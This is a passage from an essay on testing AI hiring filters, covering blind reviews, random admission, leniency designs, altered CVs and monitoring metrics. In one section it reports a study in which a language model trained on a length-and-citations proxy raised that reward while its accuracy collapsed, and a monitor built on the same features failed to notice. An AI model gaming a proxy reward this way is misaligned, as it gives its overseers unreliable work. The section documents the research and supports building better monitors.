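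An earlier experiment by Avery gives the AI some support. Showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women. But AI can also be biased. In the experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading language models favoured women and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. Replacing a sexist manager with one of those models would help some applicants and harm others.

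The fourth premise therefore holds only for judgements based on reasons that the manager could state openly and connect to the job. A prejudiced manager can still invent such a reason, for example that the drivers won't trust a woman. The firm can check whether that is true, and even if it is, a responsible person wouldn't build the drivers' prejudice into the target.

### AI interviews

In the comparisons so far, the person and the score mostly use the same information, but newer systems collect more. In an *AI interview*, a program asks the applicant set questions, follows up on the answers and writes a report.

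*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reports help recruiters who would otherwise see only a CV and a score based on it. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only half of the recruiters' files included the report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. In the second, the application process for one junior job included the AI interview for a randomly chosen 70% or so of the 34,493 applicants.

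| | Finalists | Passed, CV only | Passed, with AI interview | Plausible range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 140 | 29% | 46% | 1 to 34 points |
| Second experiment | 70 | 34% | 54% | −3 to 43 points |

The reports probably help, but with so few finalists the size of the gain is very uncertain. They seem to help partly by checking the claims on candidates' CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated "not familiar". An outside developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings. Nobody measured how well the people hired did their jobs. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

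The recruiters in the comparison group had no information from interviews of any kind. A phone call from a person might have helped as much, although 1,108 half-hour calls would take 554 hours.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) compared AI interviewers with human ones in *Voice AI in Firms*. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants in the AI group received 12% more offers than those in the human group, and were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. The last two figures are almost the same, so the share of recruits who stayed, an early measure of their quality, was apparently about the same in both groups.

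AI interviews can also drive applicants away. Only about a quarter of those invited in Aka and colleagues' experiments completed one. In the study by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, 68% took part in a live online interview, and 40% completed a recorded one. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, the recorded interview cut the share who continued from 92% to 44%. A better ranking of those who remain may not make up for losing so many. Aka and colleagues also estimate that each hour saved for a recruiter takes about 53 hours of applicants' time.

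### Combining a person and a score

A manager and a score together usually don't beat the better of the two alone, though they should if the manager knows things that the score misses. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and the two together on the same task. The two together did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. In Cowgill's data, the best combination of the recruiters' opinions and the program's output gave the recruiters almost no weight.

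Combining human judgement with an algorithm can work if each handles the cases it is better at. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which participants made 25 hiring decisions with different kinds of recommendation. The best kind was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only where they were unsure. Participants who received it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

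This probably explains why the combined results are so often poor. A manager who reads the same CV as the program and lets his mood change its score can only make the score less accurate. If he rings Keane and learns what a convoy planner does, he adds information the program didn't have.

### Better on average, or for atypical candidates too?

An average gain can hide a loss for a small group. In an invented example, a filter and a careful manager each judge 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are atypical.

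| | Right about 950 typical applicants | Right about 50 atypical applicants | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 80% | 40% | 780 |
| Manager | 74% | 60% | 733 |
| Filter for typical, manager for atypical | 80% | 60% | 790 |

A study that reported only totals would favour the filter over the manager, correctly, and miss the best arrangement.

Hoffman and colleagues report averages across recruiters, so their study can't show whether exceptions worked better for unusual applicants. Cowgill's results are encouraging, because the people who gained most were atypical. But the company had interviewed enough people like them for the program to learn from. Aka and colleagues also found the largest gains where CVs were least informative. They measured how often a model ranked a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI interview raised this from 62% to 79%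 for junior jobs, and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. That should help someone with a short record, but Keane has a long record in another field, and questions about civilian routing software could miss it just as the CV filter did.

The standard model in *Hiring as Exploration* improved the hiring yield but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

No experiment described here compares a score with the choices of managers who had the relevant facts and half an hour for each atypical candidate, so the 60% in the table is a guess. A haulage firm could try this arrangement and still keep most of the time it now saves. If 20 of its 400 applicants had careers that were rare in the filter's data, half an hour on each would take the manager 10 hours, leaving 25 of the 35 hours saved.

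## Finding the candidates a screen wrongly rejected

A firm can test whether its managers judge atypical applicants better than its filter does only by looking at people the filter rejected. If managers read some of the rejected CVs, the firm learns how often they disagree with the filter. To learn whether the rejected people would have done the job well, it has to let some of them try the job.

### What the accepted candidates can't show

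The share of the haulage firm's shortlist that is capable, 34%, is what statisticians call the filter's *precision*. The share of all capable applicants that the filter passes is its *recall*:

recall = 17 / (17 + 23) = 42.5%

The firm can work out the filter's precision by assessing the 50 people on the shortlist. Recall also depends on how many capable people the filter rejected. That number is 23, but the firm can't learn it from the shortlist. With the same shortlist, recall would be 100% if the filter had rejected no capable people and 15% if it had rejected 100.

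Testing a score only on accepted cases can also make it look far better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that approves loans with a score and retrains the score on the results. About 1.4% of the loans the score would approve went bad when they tested it on past borrowers, compared with about 21% when they tested it on applicants drawn from the whole population. Earlier versions of the score had rated the past borrowers as safe, so that group included few of the bad risks that the score might misjudge. A supplier that tests a hiring filter only on people who got interviews has the same problem.

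### Blind review

In a blind review, managers judge a mixture of accepted and rejected CVs without knowing which is which. The haulage firm could do it like this:

1. Draw 100 of the 350 rejected CVs at random, add the 50 accepted ones, remove the scores and shuffle the pile.
2. Ask the operations manager and a depot manager to read every CV separately and mark it "interview", "reject" or "need to know more".
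3. Look up the missing facts for the CVs marked "need to know more", by telephone if necessary, and have both managers decide again.
4. Compare the two managers' decisions with each other and with the filter's.

A manager who knows that the filter rejected every CV in the pile may look for faults or for hidden talent. Seeing the scores could also sway him, as the recommendations swayed people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The "need to know more" option is for CVs like Keane's.

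Two managers each take 15 hours to read 150 CVs. That uses 30 of the 35 hours that the filter saves on one vacancy, so a firm would do this only occasionally. If it reviews one vacancy in ten, the reading time averages 3 hours per vacancy across all ten.

A quick spot check is cheaper but can easily miss the problem. A random sample of 20 rejected CVs contains 1.3 capable people on average, and the chance that it contains none is

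(327/350) × (326/349) × … × (308/331) = 0.25

or one in four. A firm that found nobody might wrongly conclude that its filter was fine. Even if the filter had rejected 47 capable people, a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in 20.

A sample of 100 contains six or seven capable people on average, and misses all 23 only about three times in 10,000. It still gives only a rough count. About 19 samples in 20 would contain between 3 and 11 capable people, so the firm would estimate that it had rejected between 10 and 39. These figures assume that the managers recognise every capable person they read about. If they recognise only 70%, they will find nobody in a spot check of 20 almost 40% of the time.

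Managers also disagree with each other, so the firm needs to know how much of their disagreement with the filter is ordinary difference of opinion. Suppose the managers judge the 100 rejected CVs as follows.

| | Depot manager would interview | Depot manager would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager would interview | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Operations manager would reject | 2 | 89 | 91 |
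| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The operations manager would have interviewed 9 of the 100 applicants the filter rejected (9%) and 3 of the 92 from the same group that the depot manager rejected (3%). He therefore disagreed with the filter's rejections about three times as often as with the depot manager's. Equal rates would have given no sign that the filter was worse than a second manager.

The six people whom both managers picked are the clearest cases where the screen and human judgement disagree. If the managers had picked their nine and eight CVs at random, they would have had fewer than one in common on average. At the rate of six in 100, there would be 21 such people among all 350.

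The firm should count the accepted CVs separately. The managers would turn down most of those too, because only 17 of the 50 applicants are capable, so combining the two counts would hide the disagreements about rejected applicants.

Agreement between managers doesn't prove that they are right. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a measure's reliability (how consistent it is) from its validity (whether it measures what it should). If both managers distrust career breaks, they will both reject Keane, as the filter did, and the review won't reveal the mistake.

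### Sampling more atypical candidates

The firm can find more capable people with a small sample by drawing more of it from applicants with unusual records. Suppose 20 of the 350 rejected applicants have unusual records and 6 of those 20 are capable, while 17 of the other 330 are capable. The firm draws 10 CVs from each group.

| Sample of 20 | Capable people expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
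| Drawn at random from all 350 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 10 with rare careers, 10 others | 3.5 | 0.3% |

To estimate how many capable people the filter rejected, the firm has to weight each sampled CV by the number of people it represents, which is 2 for CVs with rare careers and 33 for the others. If the managers find three capable people with rare careers and one other, the estimate is 3 × 2 + 1 × 33, or 39. Without that one other person, it is 6. Because a single CV can change the estimate this much, the uneven sample is poor for estimating the total, though it is good for showing that the filter rejects capable people with rare careers.

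Somebody also has to decide which careers are rare. Li and colleagues' exploration bonus could rank the rejected applicants by how unusual they are, but only on traits that the software records. To catch other rare careers, someone could skim the 350 most recent job titles, which would take about half an hour at five seconds each.

### Random admission

An employer can interview a few randomly chosen people from below the cut-off and track the performance of those it hires. Any who do the job well would have been false rejections, regardless of what managers thought of their CVs.

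The employer first decides what will count as success, such as full lorries and the drivers' trust after a year. It then picks people at random from those the filter rejected and adds them to the normal shortlist, without telling the interviewers which candidates they are. Later, it compares their results with those of people who passed the filter. Because the choice is random, the people picked represent everyone the filter rejected, including people with strengths that no CV shows.

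A single vacancy is too small for this. If the haulage firm interviewed 10 of its 350 rejected applicants, it would have about an even chance of meeting no capable ones. A large employer could add one rejected applicant to each of 100 similar shortlists and would expect to meet about seven capable people. If it met seven, it could estimate that between 3% and 14% of the people it rejects are capable. If it met 70 in 1,000, the range would narrow to between 6% and 9%.

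The employer still sees job performance only for the people it hires, so selective labels remain a problem at the interview stage. To avoid this, it would have to hire some people at random, which few employers would accept, or give everyone in the draw a paid trial, such as a day spent planning last month's deliveries.

Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the results to test scoring methods. Of these loans, 66% went bad (the borrower fell at least three months behind), compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. At the usual rate, about 530 fewer of the random loans would have gone bad.

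Screening can't explain the whole difference. Apart from the random loans, Monedo had accepted about 69% of the applicants in the data. Even if everyone it rejected would have defaulted, the default rate for the whole pool would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period. An employer that tries random admission should compare the randomly admitted candidates with others who applied for the same vacancies in the same months.

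A cheaper method is to estimate the missing results. Kozodoi and colleagues assign each rejected applicant a probability of defaulting, which can come from the existing score. They use that probability to draw a random outcome for each one, measure how well the score does on accepted and rejected applicants together, and repeat this many times. In their simulation, this roughly halved the error in estimating how many approved loans would go bad. But the method would not help Keane, because a filter that underrates convoy planners would also give a low estimate of how she would have done.

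Random admission is fair in one sense, since every rejected applicant has the same chance, but it can harm the people it selects. In the haulage example, about 93 of every 100 people selected would prepare for an interview and turn out not to be capable. Someone might also leave a secure job for one she can't do, just as some of Monedo's borrowers probably took on debts that a normal check would have prevented. The employer can reduce the harm by telling applicants that it fills a few interview places by lottery. It should also add places for the lottery, so that nobody on the normal shortlist loses one.

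Universities have also used lotteries. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) compares these groups in the Netherlands. A degree course suits this kind of comparison because the university records whether each student finishes.

Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants can also test whether managers judge CVs better than the filter does, if they assess the CVs blind before the interviews. Suppose a large employer draws 200 rejected applicants at random, and 13 turn out to be capable. From the CVs alone, its managers would have interviewed 16 of the 200.

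| | Capable among the 16 the managers wanted | Capable among the other 184 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers see something the filter misses | 8 (50%) | 5 (3%) |
| Managers add nothing | 1 (6%) | 12 (7%) |

In both cases, a blind review alone would show that managers disagree with 16 of the 200 rejections. The employer can tell whether to listen to the managers only by following up all 200 candidates.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

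Large employers often divide applications among several recruiters, some stricter than others. If CVs are assigned at random, each recruiter should get a similar mix of applicants, so differences in their results show what happens when a firm lets more people through. Economists call this a *leniency design*. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea to compare strict and lenient bail judges.

Suppose a strict recruiter passes 20 of every 100 applicants, and 8 of them get the job and do well. A lenient recruiter passes 30 of every 100, and 11 do well. The 10 extra people account for 3 extra successes:

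(11 − 8) / (30 − 20) = 30%

These 10 are the *marginal candidates*, whom the lenient recruiter would pass and the strict one would reject. If anyone with at least a 20% chance of success is worth interviewing, the strict recruiter is rejecting people he should pass. The firm doesn't need to know how any rejected applicant would have done, since it only counts the successes among the candidates each recruiter passed.

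The calculation relies on three assumptions, which *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains using patent examiners. The first is that applicants are assigned to recruiters at random, or as good as at random once the researcher allows for known differences such as the type of job. The second is that a recruiter affects the result only by passing or rejecting the applicant. This assumption fails if lenient recruiters also coach the people they pass.

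Finally, the recruiters must rank applicants in the same order and differ only in their cutoffs. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes this assumption for judges, where a lenient judge would release everyone whom a strict judge releases. For atypical candidates, this is the most doubtful of the assumptions. Suppose the strict recruiter is a former soldier. He passes 2 other former soldiers whom the lenient recruiter would reject, and both do well. The lenient recruiter passes 12 people whom the strict one would reject, and 3 of them do well. The difference in passes is still 10, but the difference in successes is only 1, so the formula gives 10%, even though 5 of these 14 people, or 36%, did well.

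The result can still be valid if recruiters disagree slightly about the order of applicants. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that, with many recruiters, a weaker condition is enough. For each applicant, the recruiters who would pass her must be more lenient on average than those who would reject her. They cite a 2026 study of courts where several judges hear the same case, which found that judges often ranked cases differently, but not by enough to cause much bias. In a study of radiologists, however, differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency, and less skilled people are likely to make mistakes that change the order.

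The researcher must also exclude each application from the estimate of its recruiter's leniency that is used for that application. Otherwise a recruiter who has read five CVs, including one from an outstanding applicant, looks lenient partly because of that applicant, and the comparison again mixes leniency with applicant quality.

Li and colleagues used this method on CV screening at their Fortune 500 firm. Among the 54 recruiters who had each read more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile for leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The applicants passed by strict recruiters were no more likely to get the job than those passed by lenient ones. If the recruiters had been good judges, the strict ones' choices should have done better in interviews, because strict recruiters passed only the applicants they liked best. Among the marginal candidates, those with high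 scores from the models got the job more often than those with low scores.

A firm with records from before it installed its filter could run the same check by scoring the old applications and seeing how the marginal candidates with low scores had done. If many had done well, the filter would now be rejecting good people. The haulage firm can't do this, because one manager read every application.

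A firm that already scores candidates can study the marginal ones more directly by reading the CVs just below the cut-off. The haulage manager could read the CVs ranked 51st to 70th in 2 hours. This would show whether his cut-off is slightly too strict, but he wouldn't find Keane if she were ranked 300th. The leniency design has the same limitation, because it provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient recruiter would reject.

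### Altered CVs

A firm can also find out what its filter responds to by changing one feature of a CV, keeping the qualifications the same, and comparing the scores. To test for career gaps, the firm might take 200 old CVs, make a copy of each with an 18-month gap, and count how many copies drop below the cut-off. The test doesn't affect any applicants, and if the supplier allows it, the firm can run it before buying the software.

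Changing only one feature of a CV is hard. Extending Keane's army service by 18 months would close the gap in her CV, but it would also give her more experience. Moving all her earlier dates forward by 18 months would keep her experience the same, but she would seem to have started work later and might look younger. A careful tester tries both changes and checks whether the results agree.

Castleman and colleagues describe two requirements that a test like this can check. A relevant change, such as losing a required skill, should affect the decision, while an irrelevant one, such as a different name, should not. They used language models to edit their CVs, then checked 80 of the resulting pairs by hand and removed four with errors, such as a skill changed only in the summary. An employer can use the same procedure on its own job descriptions, but should expect to check the edits.

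Changing one feature at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the cut-off is 60 points and Keane's CV scores 41. Removing the gap alone raises it to 49, and describing her army work in civilian terms alone raises it to 55. Neither is enough, but making both changes raises it to 63. A test that checked only whether each change reversed the decision would wrongly clear both features.

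Testing with altered CVs can show which features affect the score, but not whether they should. If people with long employment gaps did worse as planners, a small penalty for gaps might be reasonable. The method also detects only the effects of features that the tester thinks to alter.

### Inferring a language model's weights

An employer that screens candidates with a language model may have no list of weights to inspect. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) extends the altered-CV test to infer which weights would explain a model's decisions. All five researchers work at Malt, a French freelance marketplace, and they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is in use on the platform they studied.

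They built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining different skills, experience, pay rates, reputations on the platform, names and other features. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had the model rate the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairs on a scale of 10. Because every feature varied independently, a simple regression could estimate how much each one changed the rating. The table shows some of these changes relative to a strong candidate who matched the project.

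| Change to the profile | Effect on the rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | about 0 |

A weighted sum of these effects explained 90% of the variation in the model's ratings. The weighting is a problem for developers who have the right skills but are new to the platform, because they lose more points than established developers with the wrong skills. The model also marked down freelancers who charged less than the client had offered, and its output sometimes included the explanation that a low rate might indicate limited experience.

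The average effect of a name was close to zero, but it varied slightly with the rest of the profile. For instance, having no history on the platform counted against men with Arabic-sounding names slightly more than against men with European names, while too little experience counted against them slightly less. Skills and demographic details also counted for more when the model compared profiles side by side than when it rated each one separately. An employer should therefore test the model with the same instructions it uses for real applicants.

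The weights don't show whether recruiters would agree with them. Hoffmann and colleagues propose finding out by having recruiters rate the same profiles, but they haven't yet done so. The recruiters would know that the profiles were invented, but they would have a reason to answer honestly because they would later receive candidate recommendations based on their ratings. The researchers would then estimate the recruiters' weights the same way they estimated the model's.

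A small version would be practical for the haulage firm. Five features with two options each make 32 profiles, which the manager could rate in a little over 3 hours. The weight of a career gap is the average rating of the 16 profiles with a gap minus the average of the 16 without. If a gap lowers the filter's scores by 12 points and the manager's ratings by 2, the firm has found a specific difference to look into, though it still wouldn't know which weight better predicts good planning.

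### Choosing a method

The haulage firm could start with altered CVs, then run a blind review of 20 rejected applications, half of them from people with rare careers. If each manager spent half an hour on each rare-career application and six minutes on each of the others, the review would take six hours per manager. That would give the firm a good chance of finding Keane or someone like her. A large employer has the resources for random admission as well, and should use it before letting managers overrule the filter on a large scale.

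| Method | Does it detect disagreement with managers? | Does it detect people who would have met the target? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Yes, and estimates how common it is | Only as well as the managers can judge | Mistakes that the managers share with the filter |
| Random admission | Only if managers also judge the same CVs blind | Yes, among those who get the job or a trial | Rare kinds of candidate, unless the draw is large |
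| Strict and lenient reviewers | No | Yes, but only among marginal candidates | Anyone whom every reviewer would reject |
| Altered CVs | No, only what changes the score | No | Features that nobody thought to change |
| Inferred weights, compared with managers' | Yes, for each feature tested | No | Features left out of the profiles |

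## Checking whether a metric still tracks its purpose

A CV filter that passes a review of its rejections this year can still go wrong next year, because the supplier may retune it, applicants may learn what it rewards, or the job may change. A firm will notice only if it keeps measuring the target and compares it with the proxy each time somebody adjusts the system.

### Recording the proxy beside the target

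The firm needs a slower, more expensive measure of the target to compare with the score. Time to full productivity is available earliest, but it depends on the training as well as the person. Retention is easy to record, though people sometimes stay because nobody else will hire them. Later performance is closest to what the firm wants, but measuring it takes a year or more and usually relies on a supervisor's opinion.

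Suppose a logistics company fills 400 planning jobs every quarter using one filter, and raises the cut-off a little each time. Six months after hiring people, it checks how many of them can plan a full day's routes without help.

| Quarter hired | Average score | Working unaided after six months | When the company finds out | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 62% | Quarter 3 | Continue |
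| 2 | 64 | 66% | Quarter 4 | Continue |
| 3 | 68 | 70% | Quarter 5 | Continue |
| 4 | 71 | 71% | Quarter 6 | Continue |
| 5 | 74 | 66% | Quarter 7 | Stop raising the cut-off |
| 6 | 77 | 60% | Quarter 8 | Sound the alarm |

With 400 hires a quarter, two quarters can differ by about 6 percentage points by chance. The fall from 71% to 66% is within that range, so it justifies a pause and a closer look. The fall to 60% is too large to dismiss as chance. The company should return to the quarter 4 cut-off while it investigates. By then it has hired 1,200 people in quarters 5 to 7 under stricter cut-offs. It could have avoided most of this by waiting for the results of each cut-off before trying the next.

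Something other than the filter may have caused the drop, such as harder routes or a competitor that started hiring the best planners. The company can check by keeping the old cut-off for a random quarter of its vacancies. If those hires still reach about 70%, the stricter cut-off is the likely cause. If they have also fallen to 60%, something else has changed.

These curves cover only the people the company hired, and the average hire can improve while the filter rejects a growing number of capable applicants. The company therefore needs a third curve, such as the percentage of rejected applicants its managers would have interviewed after a blind review.

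### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run online experiments have a quicker safeguard. They show a change to a random half of their users and compare the two halves on the metric they hope to raise. They also watch a few *guardrail metrics*, which they only want to keep from getting worse. They set a limit for each guardrail in advance and reject any change that exceeds a limit, however good the main result. If the Bing experiment, in which a fault raised revenue, had run long enough, visits per user would have been a sensible guardrail.

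The lack of a statistically significant fall in the guardrail metric is not enough reason to pass a change, since a small test would seldom detect a fall. Suppose an employer tries a faster screen and will accept a fall of up to 5 points in six-month retention, which is now 80%. With 100 hires under each screen, retention is 2 points lower under the new one. The plausible range for the true difference runs from 13 points lower to 9 points higher, so the fall could be well over the 5-point limit. With 2,000 hires under each, the same 2-point fall would give a range from 4.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher, and the new screen would pass because the whole range is within the limit.

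Few employers hire that many people for one kind of job. Retention also can't reveal false rejections, since it might stay the same even if a filter rejected every former soldier. A better guardrail against false rejections is the share of shortlisted people whose careers are rare in the training data, which is available the same day. If it drops from 5% to 1% after an update, somebody should read the rejected CVs. But if the firm pays recruiters to keep the share at 5%, they may fill the places with anyone whose career looks unusual, making the guardrail another proxy.

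### Testing a proxy against past experiments

A quick measure could replace a slow one if raising the first reliably raised the second. A past correlation doesn't show this, because it may disappear when the firm changes the proxy directly, as it did with the planning certificate. For example, planners who finish their induction within two weeks may tend to be better a year later, but shortening everyone's induction to two weeks wouldn't make anyone learn faster.

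Randomised experiments can show whether raising the proxy helps. A firm that has run several can compare how much each change moved the proxy with how much it later moved the target. The results might look like this, in percentage points:

| Change tested | Finished induction in two weeks | Good planner after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Skills test before the interview | +6 | +4 |
| Two interviewers instead of one | +3 | +2 |
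| Shorter interviews | −4 | −3 |
| Shorter induction | +20 | 0 |

The proxy gives a fair idea of the result for the first three changes, which affected whom the firm hired, but not for the last, which affected the induction itself. The firm could reasonably use it to judge another change to its interviews, but not a change to its training. Even for interviews, three experiments provide only limited evidence.

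Small experiments can also make a useless proxy look good. If one group happens to contain more strong planners, it will do better on both measures even if the change had no effect. To avoid this, the firm can split each group at random and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the target in the other, so that chance differences in one half don't affect both measurements.

### A rolling correlation

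Developers who train a language model can continuously check the proxy against the target. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested such a monitor while training a model on a deliberately bad proxy. The model answered yes-or-no legal questions, and its reward depended only on the length of the answer and the number of citations and legal terms in it. They also recorded, but didn't use in training, a "true" reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

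One monitor calculates the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a moving window of 128 answers. The correlation should be close to 1 for a good proxy and drift towards zero or below for a bad one. Over about 15,000 answers, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation also stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

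The model gave an answer 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. The proxy rewarded longer text than the length limit allowed, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end, so the text often hit the limit before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They trained one model once, with a proxy that never measured correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor would catch a proxy that tracks correctness at first and later stops.

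The monitor also needs many cases with known outcomes. Sahoo and Shenk had the correct answer to every question, but an employer waits months to learn how each hire performs and never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Even in their experiment, the true reward became sparse. If the model answered as rarely at the end of training as in the test, only about 14 of the last 128 responses contained an answer.

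Selection causes a further problem. In the bell-curve model, the correlation falls from 0.4 among all applicants to 0.18 among the top 10%, so a monitor that covers only those people would show 0.18 even if the filter worked exactly as intended. With 128 people, that is barely distinguishable from zero. Statisticians can adjust for this with the formula

correlation among all = r₀u / √(1 − r₀² + r₀²u²)

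where r₀ is the correlation among the people selected and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those selected. For the top 10%, u is about 2.4, and the formula turns 0.18 back into 0.4. But it assumes that the score relates to ability in the same way below the cut-off as above it, which is exactly what is in doubt for someone like Keane.

A correlation also doesn't measure the level of the target. If every new hire were worse than last year's by the same amount, the correlation could stay the same, so the firm still needs the two curves.

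Sahoo and Shenk tried another monitor that scored how lawyerly each answer looked. It used the same features as the proxy, mainly length, so its score rose to 0.98 out of 1 while accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that a monitor must be structurally independent of the proxy. An employer would have the same problem if it checked a CV score with a second score based on the same keywords.

### Error profiles

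Overall accuracy can hold steady while one group of people bears most of the errors. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes examining a system's *error profile*, meaning its rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection, for each social group. In its example, a system with 90% overall accuracy is correct for 97% of one group but only 65% of another.

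The law professors Cofone and Strandburg treat the people who design and use automated decision systems as agents of the public who may put their own interests first. They see signs that this has happened when a system makes many more errors of one kind than the other, or when its errors fall more heavily on one group. When capable applicants are plentiful, a false rejection at the first screen does an employer almost no harm, but every unsuitable person who gets through wastes an interview. The employer therefore has a reason to prefer a filter that makes many false rejections. If it also has better information about men than about women, it can avoid wasted interviews by rejecting more women.

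Under the proposal, a decision-maker with a suspicious profile would have to justify it and disclose more about the design. The profile would not count as proof, because avoiding unnecessary interviews also benefits society, and criminal courts deliberately accept more wrongful acquittals to prevent wrongful convictions.

The haulage firm's filter rejects 23 of 40 capable applicants (58%) and accepts 33 of the 360 others (9%). It makes more errors on the others, but at a lower rate. Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to be symmetric, but that depends on how many applicants are in each group. If the filter got a random 10% of each group wrong, it would reject 4 capable people and accept 36 others. When there are too few places for all the capable applicants, any filter will also have to reject some of them.

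Comparing groups avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a review finds that the filter rejected 6 of 7 capable applicants with rare careers (86%) and 17 of the 33 other capable applicants (52%). A shortage of places can't explain why the rejection rate was so much higher in the first group.

The profile is only as reliable as the standard used to count errors. Cofone and Strandburg want to compare each decision with the one that would be right for society, and suggest approximating that standard by reviewing a sample of cases intensively. As a minimum, they accept comparison with training or test data. That minimum would have been too weak for the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the software predicted its label, cost, about equally well for Black and White patients.

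### Disparities hidden by pooling jobs

Comparing groups can still miss a problem if the figures combine many jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by Pymetrics, a hiring-software company. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to use people's game play to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the Pymetrics database. The company supplied the data but had no veto over the research.

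American regulators compare groups using the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 indicates *adverse impact* if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all jobs, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the rule.

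The results were worse when measured job by job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If Pymetrics had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

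Pooling results across jobs hides this. Suppose ten jobs each attract equal numbers of Black and White applicants, and the filter passes 58% of White applicants for every job. It passes 56% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 30% for the tenth. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is 0.52 for the tenth job but 0.92 for all ten jobs pooled.

When researchers check hundreds of positions, some will fail the test by chance. Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for this; without the adjustment, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, so the researchers expect their totals to be too low. They had no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many rejections were mistaken. Adverse impact alone also doesn't make a practice illegal.

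Pymetrics had already published pooled audits that found no such problem. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. She recommends admitting applicants at random for each position and repeating this regularly, because the work probably changes faster than the algorithm.

The data also shows what happened to people who applied to several employers, which no single employer could see. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation at all. On average, a position rejected 42% of applicants. If each had done so independently, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. The people who got no recommendation may still have been suitable for some jobs. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 models recommended each person.

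### Override and appeal rates

Many firms can already count how often reviewers overrule the filter and how often rejected applicants appeal. A high rate of either is a reason to investigate. If a reviewer reads 60 rejected CVs and sends 12 of the applicants to interview, the filter may be at fault, but so may the reviewer, since the recruiters who most often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. If all 12 are former soldiers, the firm at least knows which rule to check.

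A low override rate might mean that the filter is good, that the reviewer trusts it too much, or that she hasn't opened the rejected CVs. Two overrides are 0.6% of 350 rejections but 20% of the 10 rejected CVs she read, so the firm should record how many she reads.

Suppose an employer has a reviewer check the CVs that its filter rejects. It can test her by adding ten old CVs that the filter rejected but two managers agreed were worth an interview. If she rescues two of those ten and four from the rest of the pile, she is catching about a fifth of the filter's mistakes, so the rest of the pile probably contained around 20. With only ten test CVs this is a rough estimate, but it would show that the low number of overrides wasn't evidence of a good filter.

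Appeals are harder to interpret because applicants decide whether to make them. If 4 of 350 rejected people appeal and 3 succeed, the appeal rate is about 1% and the success rate is 75%. Neither figure shows how many of the other 346 had a good case. Keane received only a form email, so she has no grounds for an appeal even if the firm allows one. Cofone and Strandburg observe that disfavoured groups often have fewer resources to seek redress, so appeals may be rare where errors are common.

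### What the law requires auditors to check

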